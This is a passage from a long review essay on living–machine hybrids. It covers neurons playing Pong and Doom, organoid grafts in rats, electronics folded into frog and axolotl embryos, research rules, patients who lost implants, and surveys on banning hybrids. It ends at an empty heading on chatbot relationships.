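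Inspecting the code before birth would achieve little. A xenobot has the same DNA as an ordinary frog, and neurobots made by a single procedure have different nervous systems, so an inspector would have to examine the finished cluster. Monitoring it afterwards would also be difficult. A robot can record its commands and sensor readings, but Fotowat and colleagues could film a neurobot's neurons in only one plane of focus and lost sight of them when it rolled over. Flattened neurobots stayed in focus better but tended to move less. As for built-in values, nobody knows how to give a cluster of cells a goal and then check that it is still there.

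Responsibility for the present clusters is easy to trace, because a few named people made them by hand. The team disagrees about whether those people understand the process well enough. In the essay by Blackiston and colleagues, Blackiston compares the clusters to wind-up toys whose movements he can predict, whereas Levin stresses that nobody could have foreseen from the frog's genome what its cells would do. Both may be right, since Blackiston is describing designs he has already tested, while Levin's point applies to new ones. For new designs, the tracing condition could fail in the first generation.

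## Experiments that join nervous tissue to electronics

Neurobots contain neurons but no machine parts. Other laboratories grow neurons on electrodes that can both stimulate the cells and record their activity, so living tissue and a computer can be connected in a loop.

1. Software turns a fact about some world, such as the position of a ball, into electrical pulses at chosen electrodes.
2. Neurons near those electrodes fire, and the activity spreads to other neurons.
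3. Other electrodes record the firing in regions that the experimenters picked in advance.
4. Software turns that firing into a movement.
5. The movement changes the world, and therefore changes the next pulses.

Solé and colleagues call devices that close such a loop "hybrots", and attribute their behaviour to the living and engineered parts together. If the loop is not closed, the electronics only drive the tissue or only record from it. This is true of some experiments whose makers speak of cyborgs.

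### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected neurons to the arcade game Pong in a loop. The researchers spread neurons from mouse embryos and neurons grown from human stem cells over an array of electrodes. *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the experiment, reports about a million cells per array.

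Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second, indicated its distance. Firing in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same short burst. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

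Kagan and colleagues expected the neurons to settle into activity that avoided the unpredictable pulses. They based this prediction on the free energy principle, the theory that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings acts to make its input less surprising.

They ran 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of each with the next fifteen. Nine mouse cultures and eleven human ones played 239 of them. The other sessions were controls, which used dishes with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, or a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. Average rally length rose only in the cultures that received information about the ball, and ended higher than in any control group.

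The empty dishes rule out the hardware as the cause of the result. The simulation moved its paddle more than the neurons did but played no better, so extra movement does not explain the result. Dishes of kidney-derived cells, which are alive but electrically inactive, did not improve either.

The effect is less clear than the main result suggests. The human cultures started worse than the empty dishes, so part of their improvement was just catching up. In rallies of more than three hits, they finished ahead of the simulated noise but not significantly ahead of the empty dishes. The statistical tests also appear to treat every session as independent, although 138 sessions with human cells came from only eleven cultures, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty.

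A second experiment of 486 sessions varied the feedback. In one condition, silence replaced the bursts. In another, the ball bounced after a miss and play continued. Only cultures given the full feedback improved during a session, and they showed no significant improvement from day to day over three days. No condition gave a culture the feedback produced by another culture's play. That comparison would show whether the feedback has to depend on the culture's own play, or whether bursts and noise at any time push the neurons towards firing that happens to suit the game.

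DishBrain is an agent only in a limited sense. It acts on a simulated world and, if Kagan and colleagues are right, has something like a goal of receiving predictable input. But it can act only while the software runs, and Baltieri and colleagues describe neurons in a dish as having little autonomy, at least without a body. DishBrain also has no offspring. A new culture grown from the same stem cells inherits their genes but none of the connections that an earlier culture formed during play.

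### The dispute over "sentience"

The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused more controversy than the data. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not mention feeling, and a thermostat that learns when a household gets up would arguably satisfy it. Most readers would understand the word in the moral sense, which requires feeling.

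*A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with thirty authors, reported a widespread negative reaction among scientists. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones admired the work but called the results "simple" circuit responses. Kagan's team replied that the field lacks agreed terms and invited other scientists to help agree on them.

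The NESS (2022), a sceptics' society, also objected to the claim that the neurons play Pong. The cells never see a screen. As Scientific American explained, researchers converted the stimulation and the responses into a picture of the game. The NESS argued that the researchers could have drawn the same signals in hundreds of other ways. This is a fair complaint about the publicity, but it doesn't undermine the main finding that the cultures' firing came to fit the ball signal better.

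Evidence that the cultures learn does not show whether they feel anything, and the same is true of the rat neurons that steered a robot. Deciding whether such tissue has moral status requires a separate argument.

### Neurons as a commercial product

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, launched a commercial unit called the CL1 in 2025 and, according to Tom's Hardware, scheduled shipments for that June. By May 2026, the company's staff were loading cortical and hippocampal cells into units that went into server racks for people to study over the internet, according to Arab News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026). FinalSpark, a Swiss company, offers similar remote access to brain organoids on electrodes.

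In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of human neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* reports that roughly 200,000 cells were used, a quarter of its figure for Pong, and that they are "not very good at it". Doom is much more complex than Pong, with a three-dimensional maze, enemies and weapons.

It is unclear how much of the playing the neurons do. Their firing reaches the game through a decoder, a program that learns to turn it into commands. In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) quotes a warning from Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the notes that accompany the code. Cole says that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it begins to choose the actions itself. A video of good play therefore cannot show whether the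 neurons contribute. To test this, Cole included settings that remove the neurons' contribution. If the game goes equally well without it, the neurons were adding nothing.

The stronger evidence about learning still comes from Pong. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The cultures did better when the programs were limited to about the same amount of play. This result concerns learning speed, which need not matter for a program that can play millions of games.

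The decoder also affects what a later hybrid could inherit. A technician can copy a trained decoder from one CL1 to another in seconds, but nobody can copy the connections between 200,000 living neurons. The next unit would therefore inherit skill at Doom only to the extent that the decoder had learned it. A new culture would have to relearn whatever depended on the neurons, and the copied decoder might not work well with that culture.

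### Human organoids in rat brains

Human neurons grown in a dish can develop only so far, because they have no blood supply and receive no input from a body. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues from Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford transplanted human brain organoids into the cortex of rats a few days old. The rats lacked the immune cells that would have rejected the tissue. Over the following months, the grafts grew to fill about a third of one side of the brain, and their neurons became larger and more complex than neurons from the same source grown in a dish.

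Human neurons in the graft fired when the experimenters moved the rats' whiskers, so signals from the rat's body reached them. To test whether signals also travelled from the graft to the rat, the team gave the organoids a light-sensitive protein before transplanting them, and ran an optical fibre to the graft. Blue light made the human neurons fire. Thirsty rats received water if they licked a spout during blue light, but not during red light. After about two weeks of training, the rats licked more for blue than for red.

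Rats whose organoids lacked the light-sensitive protein did not learn the difference, so the other rats were not simply seeing the blue light or feeling its warmth. Those rats learned to act on a signal that began in human cells, much as they might learn to act on a sound. The experiment does not show that the human tissue did the learning.

The rat is the agent in this experiment. Rats with grafts did about as well as rats without them in tests of movement and memory, and they did not develop seizures. The animal is a chimera, a mixture of cells from two species, and the fibre is its only machine part. In the same year, Duygu Kuzum's laboratory in San Diego came closer to a lasting hybrid by placing transparent electrodes over human organoids in the brains of mice and recording the organoids' responses to flashes of light. In both experiments, surgeons implanted the human tissue in the brain,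 where it contributes nothing to eggs or sperm, so any pups would be born without it.

### Electronics that an embryo folds into its brain

An electrode pushed into a mature brain always does some damage, since the neurons already connect at scales much finer than any wire. Jia Liu's laboratory at Harvard tries to avoid this by adding the electronics before the brain forms. A vertebrate's brain begins as the neural plate, a flat sheet of cells on the embryo's surface. The sheet folds into a tube, and the front of the tube grows into the brain. If a soft enough mesh of electrodes lies on the sheet at the right moment, the folding tissue carries it inside and spreads it out.

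Liu's group first did something similar in human brain organoids, using stretchable electronics that could record for months (Harvard SEAS, 2022). The review *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* notes that studies of organoids with electronics inside them have mainly shown stable, passive recording.

In *Brain implantation of soft bioelectronics via embryonic development*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) moved from organoids to living embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and the axolotl, a salamander that can regrow lost body parts.

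The team's earlier mesh cut through the frog embryos. Its plastic coating had an elastic modulus (a measure of how strongly a material resists stretching) of about 4 billion pascals, and the embryo's was about 74 pascals. A strip's resistance to bending is proportional to *Ebh*³, where *E* is the modulus, *b* the width and *h* the thickness. The team replaced the plastic with a rubbery fluorine-based polymer with a modulus of about 300,000 pascals. A one-micrometre-thick strip of this polymer bends nearly 7,000 times more easily than a strip of the original 0.8-micrometre coating of the same width.

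When the frog embryos were less than a day old, the researchers peeled away the membrane around each one and slid the embryo under a mesh anchored to a silicon wafer, so that the mesh's electrodes lay on the neural plate. The plate then folded into a tube around the electrodes. The rear of the plate, which becomes the spinal cord, grows to three times its original length, compared with about 1.3 times for the front. That growth would have overstretched the mesh, so the design included small blockers to keep the mesh away from the rear. When the team added the mesh one developmental stage later, it stayed on the surface of the tube.

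The electronic mesh is present almost from the beginning of the nervous system, though the embryo has existed for most of a day without it. In the tadpoles, the mesh reached the forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain, and electrodes touched individual neurons.

In the frogs, the team recorded from four electrodes as the brain developed. At first, slow waves travelled from the forebrain to the midbrain. Faster waves followed, with no consistent delay between electrodes, and later the electrodes picked up impulses from single neurons. Drugs that act on neurons changed these signals in the expected ways, so the signals were not just electrical noise. The electrodes' electrical properties stayed stable for seven days after implantation in the three samples tested.

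For the axolotls, the team made a denser mesh with 32 electrodes. Several electrodes could pick up the same neuron, which made the neuron easier to recognise from one day to the next. In one embryo, they followed 20 neurons for five days.

Sheng and colleagues compared the frogs with animals that had no device. They counted neurons and neural stem cells, looked for signs of inflammation and measured the activity of genes linked to stress. In behaviour tests that continued until nine days after fertilisation, they checked whether tadpoles preferred the white side of a tank, avoided an approaching black dot and swam along the edge. None of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

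The results rule out gross damage from the implants in the first nine days, but not a modest effect on behaviour, or one that appears in the adult frog. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces*, a later review, therefore overstates the evidence when it takes the cell measurements to demonstrate that the implants did no harm to development. Some comparisons used only four samples per group, and the behaviour tests used eight or more trials. With eight per group, a test of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one and a half standard deviations or larger. The experimenters also knew which animals had implants.

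One experiment used the mesh to influence an animal as well as to record from it. After the team cut off the tails of axolotl embryos, neurons in the brain fired faster, while the firing rate in uninjured embryos stayed steady. The team then sent pulses resembling this activity through the mesh in other embryos whose tails they had removed. Over the first three days, these tails grew back faster than those of embryos with a mesh but no stimulation, but the difference had faded by the fourth day, when regrowth was nearly complete.

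Each group had five animals. Since both groups had the mesh, its presence alone cannot explain the faster growth. No group received pulses in a different pattern, so the comparison does not show whether the pulses had to resemble the response to injury.

Sheng and colleagues call the animals cyborgs, but the mesh in the frogs did not help regulate or move the body. A tadpole is an agent with or without it. A cable connected the mesh to outside recording equipment, and once the researchers detached the cable, the tadpole could swim away with an idle device in its head. The term fits the stimulated axolotls better, because the current affected how their bodies repaired themselves. But the researchers set the pulses in advance, and the tissue's response did not alter them.

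The mesh is not hereditary, even though it is present so early. It is made on a silicon wafer, and the embryo's cells contain no instructions for making another. Sheng and colleagues report no breeding, and nine-day-old tadpoles are many months from being able to breed. Any young would presumably have ordinary brains, like the pups of Clynes and Kline's rat, and a mesh implanted in them would take its form from the design file, not from the parent's mesh.

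Liu's aim is medical. In Harvard SEAS's *Cyborg tadpoles with soft, flexible neural implants*, he says that autism, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia may begin at a stage when nobody can yet measure the brain's activity. Harvard has licensed the material to Axoft, a brain–machine interface company he co-founded. Sheng and colleagues have also tried the mesh in mouse embryos and newborn rats, though only in preliminary tests. Mammalian embryos are harder to work with because they grow in a womb, so researchers would have to culture them outside it or operate inside it.

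### What the research rules cover

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the main professional guidelines for work with human stem cells. They have no legal force, but many institutions and journals follow them. The society published a full revision in 2021, and in 2025 it updated the part on embryo models, structures grown from stem cells that imitate an early embryo.

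Under these guidelines, most work with neurons in a dish or with organoids needs only the ordinary approval of the researchers' institution. According to the 2021 text, there was no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in brain organoids that would justify special review, but researchers should stay alert as organoids become more complex. An animal research committee reviews transplants into animals after birth, such as those into Revah and colleagues' rats, and should include or consult people who understand stem cells.

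The prohibitions mostly concern reproduction. Researchers may not place an embryo that mixes human and animal cells in the womb of a woman or an ape. They may not breed animals with each other if the animals carry human cells that could form eggs or sperm. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, also has a rule against funding such breeding. The 2025 update forbids growing a human embryo model to the point where it might be able to survive, and repeats an earlier ban on transferring one to a womb.

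None of these categories depends on electronics, so a culture of human neurons that spends months playing a game falls under the same provisions as one used to test a drug. The guidelines don't limit how many neurons a company may connect to a computer, how long it may train them or what kinds of feedback it may use. They require donors' permission to use their cells, although a donor may not have imagined this use. The breeding rules apply only to human cells, so they would not stop a laboratory from fitting a mesh to successive generations of frogs.

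Animal law covers some of what the stem-cell guidelines omit. Harvard's animal research committee approved Sheng and colleagues' experiments. In the European Union, Directive 2010/63 protects tadpoles once they can feed themselves. It applies to younger embryos only if researchers let them live past that point and the procedure is likely to cause them pain, distress or lasting harm.

Repeating the frog experiment in a human embryo would require growing the embryo until its neural plate appears, about eighteen days after fertilisation. Several countries, including Britain, have set a legal limit of fourteen days on growing embryos in the laboratory. The ISSCR also prohibited longer culture until 2021. It now allows such work if national law permits it, the public broadly supports it and a specialised committee approves the particular project. It has no specific rule on electronics in a human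 embryo.

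## Case reports from people with implanted devices

Unlike animals, people with implants can describe what living with a device is like. A case report can show that something happened to at least one person and how that person experienced it, but not how often it happens, because researchers and journalists tend to write about the most striking patients. It also rarely establishes the cause. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021), a New Yorker article, estimates that at least 200,000 people have a neural implant. Researchers have interviewed very few of them at length.

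### Rita Leggett's seizure warnings

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, was 49 when she joined the first human trial of a device from NeuroVista, a company in Seattle. In November 2010 a surgeon in Melbourne laid a silicone strip with sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain and ran wires under her skin to a transmitter in her chest. Computers in a laboratory identified the patterns that came before her seizures. A handheld unit then showed a red light about fifteen minutes before a seizure, which gave her time to take a drug that prevented it.

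The device only recorded, so Leggett had to notice the light and decide to act. Clynes and Kline wanted to spare their astronauts this kind of conscious attention. Leggett still came to think of the device as part of herself, and told Kenneally, "We became one."

According to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, which summarises a 2023 case report, Leggett averaged three seizures a month before the two-year trial and had none during it. The seizure-free period can't cover the whole time she had the implant, because the computers needed to record about half a dozen of her seizures before they could predict any.

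In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money, and the device had to be removed. Leggett tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. Her seizures returned after the surgery, and years later she was still grieving for the device.

Accounts differ on how far Leggett was forced to have her implant removed. Star-Telegram reports that she "was forced" to have the operation, while MIT Technology Review, quoted by jmason.ie (2024), says the company advised participants to have their implants removed. Kenneally adds that Leggett was grateful for everyone's sympathy and that they let her keep the device as long as possible. The accounts are compatible if she agreed to the operation because the only alternative was to keep an implant that nobody would support. That would differ from surgery on someone who had refused it, but she still lost the option she wanted because a company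 failed.

Other people in the trial reacted differently. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). Four felt more confident or more in control. One ignored the warnings. One became depressed because the unit was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel ill all the time. Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22, has publicly described similar distress. Her unit flashed constantly because it was correctly detecting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. She was very relieved when surgeons took it out.

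Gilbert and colleagues suggest that researchers might turn away people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. They argue that this would not deny anyone treatment, because an experimental device is not yet a treatment. But Leggett had also suffered from depression and felt ashamed of her epilepsy, so a broad screen might have excluded one of the people who gained most.

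### Deep brain stimulation and identity

A deep brain stimulator sends current into the brain through implanted electrodes, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. It acts whether or not the patient is thinking about it, so it might seem more likely than Leggett's device to change who someone is.

In 2006 a French team reported on 29 people with Parkinson's disease about two years after surgery. By Kenneally's account, 65 per cent had gone through a breakdown in a marriage or relationship and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers, although their intellect and mood were no worse than before surgery. One felt like an electronic doll. The group was small, and the team did not compare it with similar patients who had no surgery, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how common such problems are. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert, who led the interviews with the NeuroVista patients,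 suspects that people had built their relationships around the illness. If so, any equally effective treatment could have had the same effect.

Gilbert and colleagues also studied 17 people with stimulators, and report that those who had felt most alienated by their illness beforehand felt most estranged from themselves afterwards. Sanneke de Haan's group in Amsterdam interviewed 18 people who had stimulators for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some of them described feeling more like themselves.

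A newer device for people with epilepsy detects abnormal activity and automatically responds with stimulation. *Breaking research*, a press release from the publisher Taylor & Francis, describes a study that followed 12 patients with the device and their family caregivers for two years. Neither the patients nor the caregivers reported a change in the patient's personality or sense of self. Asking caregivers as well is better than relying on patients alone, but the sample is small. If one in ten patients underwent such a change, a group of 12 would include no such patient more than a quarter of the time.

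Stimulation can also affect a patient's ability to consent. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues in the Netherlands described a 62-year-old man whose stimulator relieved severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. They could find no drug or setting that gave him the benefit without the mania. Before asking him which setting he wanted, his doctors had to decide which one left him competent to choose. With the stimulator off, he could think clearly but was severely disabled. They asked him in that state, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

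### Implants without a maker

The Argus II, a retinal implant from the American company Second Sight, gave crude vision to people who had gone blind from retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent signals to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received the implant, according to Science Friday.

Second Sight's website promised Argus II users "the capacity for future hardware and software upgrades". But according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*, the company stopped offering upgrades in March 2020, when it announced that it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees. BBC's *Bionic eyes* reports that it had stopped making the Argus II to concentrate on a brain implant. According to Fierce Biotech, the company replied that it still had a limited number of external parts and offered "virtual support" to doctors.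 Users could either keep a device that might fail and might interfere with MRI scans, or have a risky operation to remove it.

Barbara Campbell's retinal implant shut down after four years of use, while she was changing trains in the New York subway. Pixel Envy's *Second Sight's Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* quotes her recalling a few beeps before her vision went dark. Another user, Ross Doerr, told Science Friday he had learned that lifetime support means "the life of the company making the promise".

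Nobody made these users give up their implants, but they risked losing what the devices did for them, so a right to refuse removal would have been little use. It would not have helped Leggett for long either, because her implant's battery was designed to last about three years. Her authority over her own body could at most have kept the device in place, and buying it would have made it her property, but to keep receiving warnings she also needed someone to replace the battery and repair broken leads.

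### Who can read, change or switch off the device

People with implants usually share control of them with a company or clinic. Leggett could silence her device's warning beep or ignore its light, but NeuroVista's computers analysed her brain activity and determined what triggered a warning. People with deep brain stimulators can often switch them off or adjust them, within limits that a clinic sets.

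A company may be able to change a device substantially without touching the patient. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. Within weeks, some of its electrode threads had pulled out of his brain and he had less control over a computer cursor. Neuralink restored his control by changing the software that interprets the implant's signals. This benefited him greatly, but it also means that how well he can use the device depends on software that Neuralink maintains.

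Some users come to experience the machine's actions as their own. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) quotes a woman who, soon after she began training with a robotic arm, switched from saying she had moved "the robotic arm" to saying "my arm". Another user got cross with themselves when the system gave a wrong command. In conference slides by Gilbert, a user wonders whether he or the computer "messed up". This uncertainty is a problem for meaningful human control, because people cannot easily answer for mistakes if they don't know which ones are theirs.

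Companies seldom publish the consent forms for their trials, so outsiders can rarely check what the companies promise participants about data, updates or later care. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (2026) recommends that researchers tell participants, before and during the study, about care after the trial, the cost of removal and the chance that money will run out. It also recommends that participants be able to request or refuse removal when they withdraw. Telling participants about these risks would make them clearer, but would not ensure that support continues.

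In March 2026 China approved an implant called NEO for people with paralysed arms and legs. Zhao and Lin describe it as the world's first invasive brain–computer interface to enter routine clinical use. They point out that China's guidelines let research participants withdraw at any time but don't cover what should then happen to the implant. A participant might want to leave a study but keep the device, with continued support, so Zhao and Lin want researchers to treat leaving the study and having the implant removed as separate decisions.

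They also worry that Hubei province has set a reimbursement price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant but has no matching arrangement for people who keep theirs. The price may encourage removal, but someone like Galvin, who wanted her device out, would need the reimbursement.

### Whether earlier consent still counts

Leggett had agreed to take part in a trial that would eventually end. Zhao and Lin accept that someone can validly consent to an implant and to its later removal, but they argue that the consent to removal may lose its authority once the person depends on the device and experiences it as part of how they act. Before surgery, nobody can know what it will be like to live with the device and then lose it, however well the researchers explain.

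One might reply that people often regret agreements, and that a promise would be worthless if it bound only those who still liked it. Zhao and Lin answer by pointing to advance directives, in which people state what medical care they would want in future. Doctors do not normally enforce these against a competent patient who has changed her mind. This is a good reason not to operate on someone who now refuses, but it does not show that the sponsor must pay to keep the device working, because a patient's change of mind cannot by itself oblige someone else to pay.

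Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, argue for such a duty on other grounds. Leggett relied on her device, trusted it and made decisions with it, so they think it may have been part of her mind under the extended mind thesis, which holds that tools outside the brain can be parts of a person's thinking. Ienca has compared removing such a device without consent to taking an organ. Cassinadri and Ienca also describe these devices more cautiously as "mind-supporting", in which case the duty to maintain them rests on the harm that losing them would do. The cautious version is easier to defend, since Leggett's loss was just as severe whether or not the device was part of her mind.

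### The developers' reply

NeuroVista had spent seventy million dollars on the technology and the trial and could not find more investors. Leaving the implant in place also had risks, because the company would not be around to help if a lead broke or the site became infected.

Removal also has risks. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* reports on BrainGate, a research implant that sits in the surface of the brain. Five participants chose to have their electrodes removed after more than a year, and three of these operations had no complications. In another, a small piece of brain tissue came out with the electrodes, with no detectable effect on the patient. In the fifth, the surgeon left some wire behind because digging further seemed unsafe. Safety alone therefore cannot justify a rule that every implant must come out when a trial ends.

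*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (2025), a systematic review, notes that discussions of "forced explantation" tend to overlook doctors' duty to avoid unnecessary harm. That duty is a fair defence for a surgeon who removes an infected implant, but a weaker one when the implant works and the only problem is that the company has failed.

Cost is the harder objection. *The ethics of explantation* (2021) quotes a group of clinicians and ethicists who argue that researchers should not have to pay even for removal if this would make the research unsustainable. The paper replies that this puts participants' basic rights second to a project's finances. That argument is convincing for removal, a single operation that a sponsor can budget for before the first surgery. Lifelong maintenance is much more expensive, and its cost is harder to predict. If the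 law had required NeuroVista to guarantee it for fifteen people, there might have been no trial, and Leggett would never have had the device. Sponsors could instead buy insurance or set aside money for a fixed number of years of support, so that participants would at least know how much support they would get.

### What the new rules require

Several proposals rely on a right to mental integrity, but this right is hard to apply to Leggett's case. Ienca and Roberto Andorno originally defined a violation as an unauthorised manipulation of neural signals that causes harm. Leggett's device only read her neural signals, so removing it did not manipulate them, unless the device counts as part of her mind. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, broadens the definition to cover harmful interference that bypasses a person's reasoning and that they have not consented to, and extends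 it to devices that have become part of someone's thinking. The 2023 case report also cited the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it does not apply in Australia, where surgeons removed the device.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy, it covers devices from design to disposal and addresses companies and research bodies as well as governments, but is not legally binding. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that it stresses explicit consent and urges governments to protect mental privacy, ensure fair access to therapeutic devices and ban non-therapeutic uses on children. Patients cannot enforce any of this until their governments pass their own laws.

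Chile had already amended its constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court relied on the amendment when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through a consumer headset. But the amendment does not expressly require manufacturers to maintain implants, nor does it expressly give patients the right to keep them.

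## Surveys of the public and observations of current practice

Few people have a brain implant, but in a democracy the public will help decide which human–machine hybrids anyone may make. Pollsters have asked Americans whether the world should ban such hybrids. Other researchers have looked at what people already do, such as role-playing a pregnancy with a chatbot or using a robot to fertilise an egg.

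### A ban on "robot-human hybrids"

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 for the first wave of its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. Of these, 64.6 per cent agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of robot-human hybrids", and 63.4 per cent agreed with a parallel statement proposing a ban on "AI-enhanced humans".

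Respondents could choose one of six levels of agreement or disagreement, or "No opinion". Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), who ran the survey, counted "somewhat agree" as agreement and left people with no opinion out of the percentages. An average of 15 per cent had no opinion on the survey's three ban statements, the third of which concerned AI sentience. If a similar share had no opinion on the hybrid ban, about 55 per cent of the whole sample supported it, including people who only "somewhat" agreed.

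In *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the Sentience Institute reports that in 2023, 72 per cent supported a ban on hybrids, 71 per cent supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 59 per cent opposed "mind uploading", the transfer of human minds to computers. These figures and the earlier ones come from different questionnaires, so the apparent rise of seven or eight points in less than two years may not reflect a change in opinion. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) describe the later questionnaire, a one-off supplement, in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. They surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, mainly about the dangers of AI, whereas the regular survey is mostly about how people should treat sentient AI.

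Responses to the statement about banning AI sentience suggest that the questionnaire made a large difference. According to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, support for that ban in the regular survey rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in the spring of 2023. It was about 70 per cent in the supplement a few weeks later. Two samples of this size would rarely differ by eight points by chance. Opinion may have shifted in those weeks, but it seems more likely that a questionnaire about extinction and loss of control made people more willing to support bans. Much of the apparent rise in opposition to hybrids probably has the same cause. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 measures across the two regular waves and found only nine statistically significant changes. They report the increased support for bans only as a change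 in raw scores.

People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In the supplement, 71 per cent said yes when asked if they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37 per cent said yes when asked if they opposed it. Consistent answers would add up to 100 per cent, not 108. The hybrid statement has always been worded in favour of a ban, so this tendency would inflate reported opposition to hybrids. Pollsters could measure the effect by asking half the sample whether they oppose a ban.

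The Sentience Institute repeated the regular survey in late 2024 with 1,099 adults from its usual panels and another 1,510 from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. A ban on sentient AI was supported by 66 per cent of the usual panels and 57 per cent of the Prolific sample. Pauketat and colleagues also averaged the answers to all three ban statements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" and "No opinion" counts as 4. The average was 4.82 for the usual panels and 4.51 for the Prolific sample. Some people must feel strongly, but average support this mild doesn't suggest a settled public demand for prohibition. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no results.

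### What people picture

The AIMS survey defined "robots/AIs" and "sentience", but not "hybrid", and the Sentience Institute acknowledges that it is unclear what respondents had in mind. The Institute describes a continuum from humans with no AI or robotic parts to disembodied AIs with no human parts. People with AI-powered hearing aids or artificial limbs fall in between, as do science-fiction characters such as Robocop. The Institute presumes that supporters of a ban were thinking of the science fiction. This is a reasonable guess, since hardly anybody wants to ban hearing aids, but the survey had no question to test it.

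Taken literally, a ban on hybrids could cover Noland Arbaugh, who uses a brain implant to move a cursor. It could also cover a dish of neurons connected to the video game Pong, though few respondents are likely to have imagined that. It would not clearly cover Levy's human–robot child, whose body would be entirely human, but some respondents may have pictured such a child.

The Sentience Institute suggests several reasons for the opposition. People may fear advanced AI in general or be prejudiced against minds not made of living tissue. They may feel that mixing the two contaminates the human part, or that hybrids threaten what makes humans special. They may also prefer things as they are. These reasons call for different policy responses. An off switch might reassure someone who worries about losing control, but it would not help someone who finds the mixture itself repugnant.

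People can support a ban on making a being and still think it would matter morally if it existed. In 2021, about 75 per cent of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and support for the bans was uncorrelated with moral consideration for sentient AIs. In the 2023 supplement, however, more cautious people tended to show less concern for how AIs are treated. The surveys did not ask how people should treat a hybrid that already exists, so the 64.6 per cent figure does not measure views about a hybrid's moral status.

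### Asking about a particular implant

Support is very different when a question names a device and its purpose. For *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021, the month the first AIMS wave began. Of these, 56 per cent thought widespread use of brain chips that let people process information much faster and more accurately would be a bad idea for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be a good one. But 77 per cent favoured brain chips that would help paralysed people move, and 64 per cent favoured them as a treatment for mental decline in old age.

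All of these chips would make a person a cyborg in the broad sense, so most Americans do not oppose cyborgs as such. They distinguish between restoring an ability and adding one. A woman who approves of the implant for paralysis and disapproves of the one for faster thinking might support a ban on "AI-enhanced humans" if she thinks of office workers with chips, but oppose it if she thinks of a patient, without changing her opinion of either implant. The AIMS percentage therefore depends partly on which example respondents think of.

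The two surveys also offered different choices. A person can think enhancement is a bad idea without wanting a global ban on it, just as many people disapprove of cosmetic surgery but would leave it legal. Support also depends on how the device works. In Pew's survey, 59 per cent said chips for enhancement would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off. Users of real implants often have less control, so people who favour an ideal device may not favour a real one.

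*Patients' Perspectives on the Derivation and Use of Organoids* (2021), by Juli Bollinger and colleagues, also reports interviews with patients in the United States, whose tissue could be used to grow organoids. The patients generally supported the research but had reservations about some uses, including work on brain tissue that might become conscious. Such interviews can't establish what share of the public agrees, but they let the interviewer explain what an organoid is and find out why someone hesitates. A patient who would happily let researchers test epilepsy drugs on neurons grown from her cells might object to a company training them to play Doom, which would raise a question about consent, namely whether her objection should bind the company.

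### Marriage and pregnancy with a chatbot

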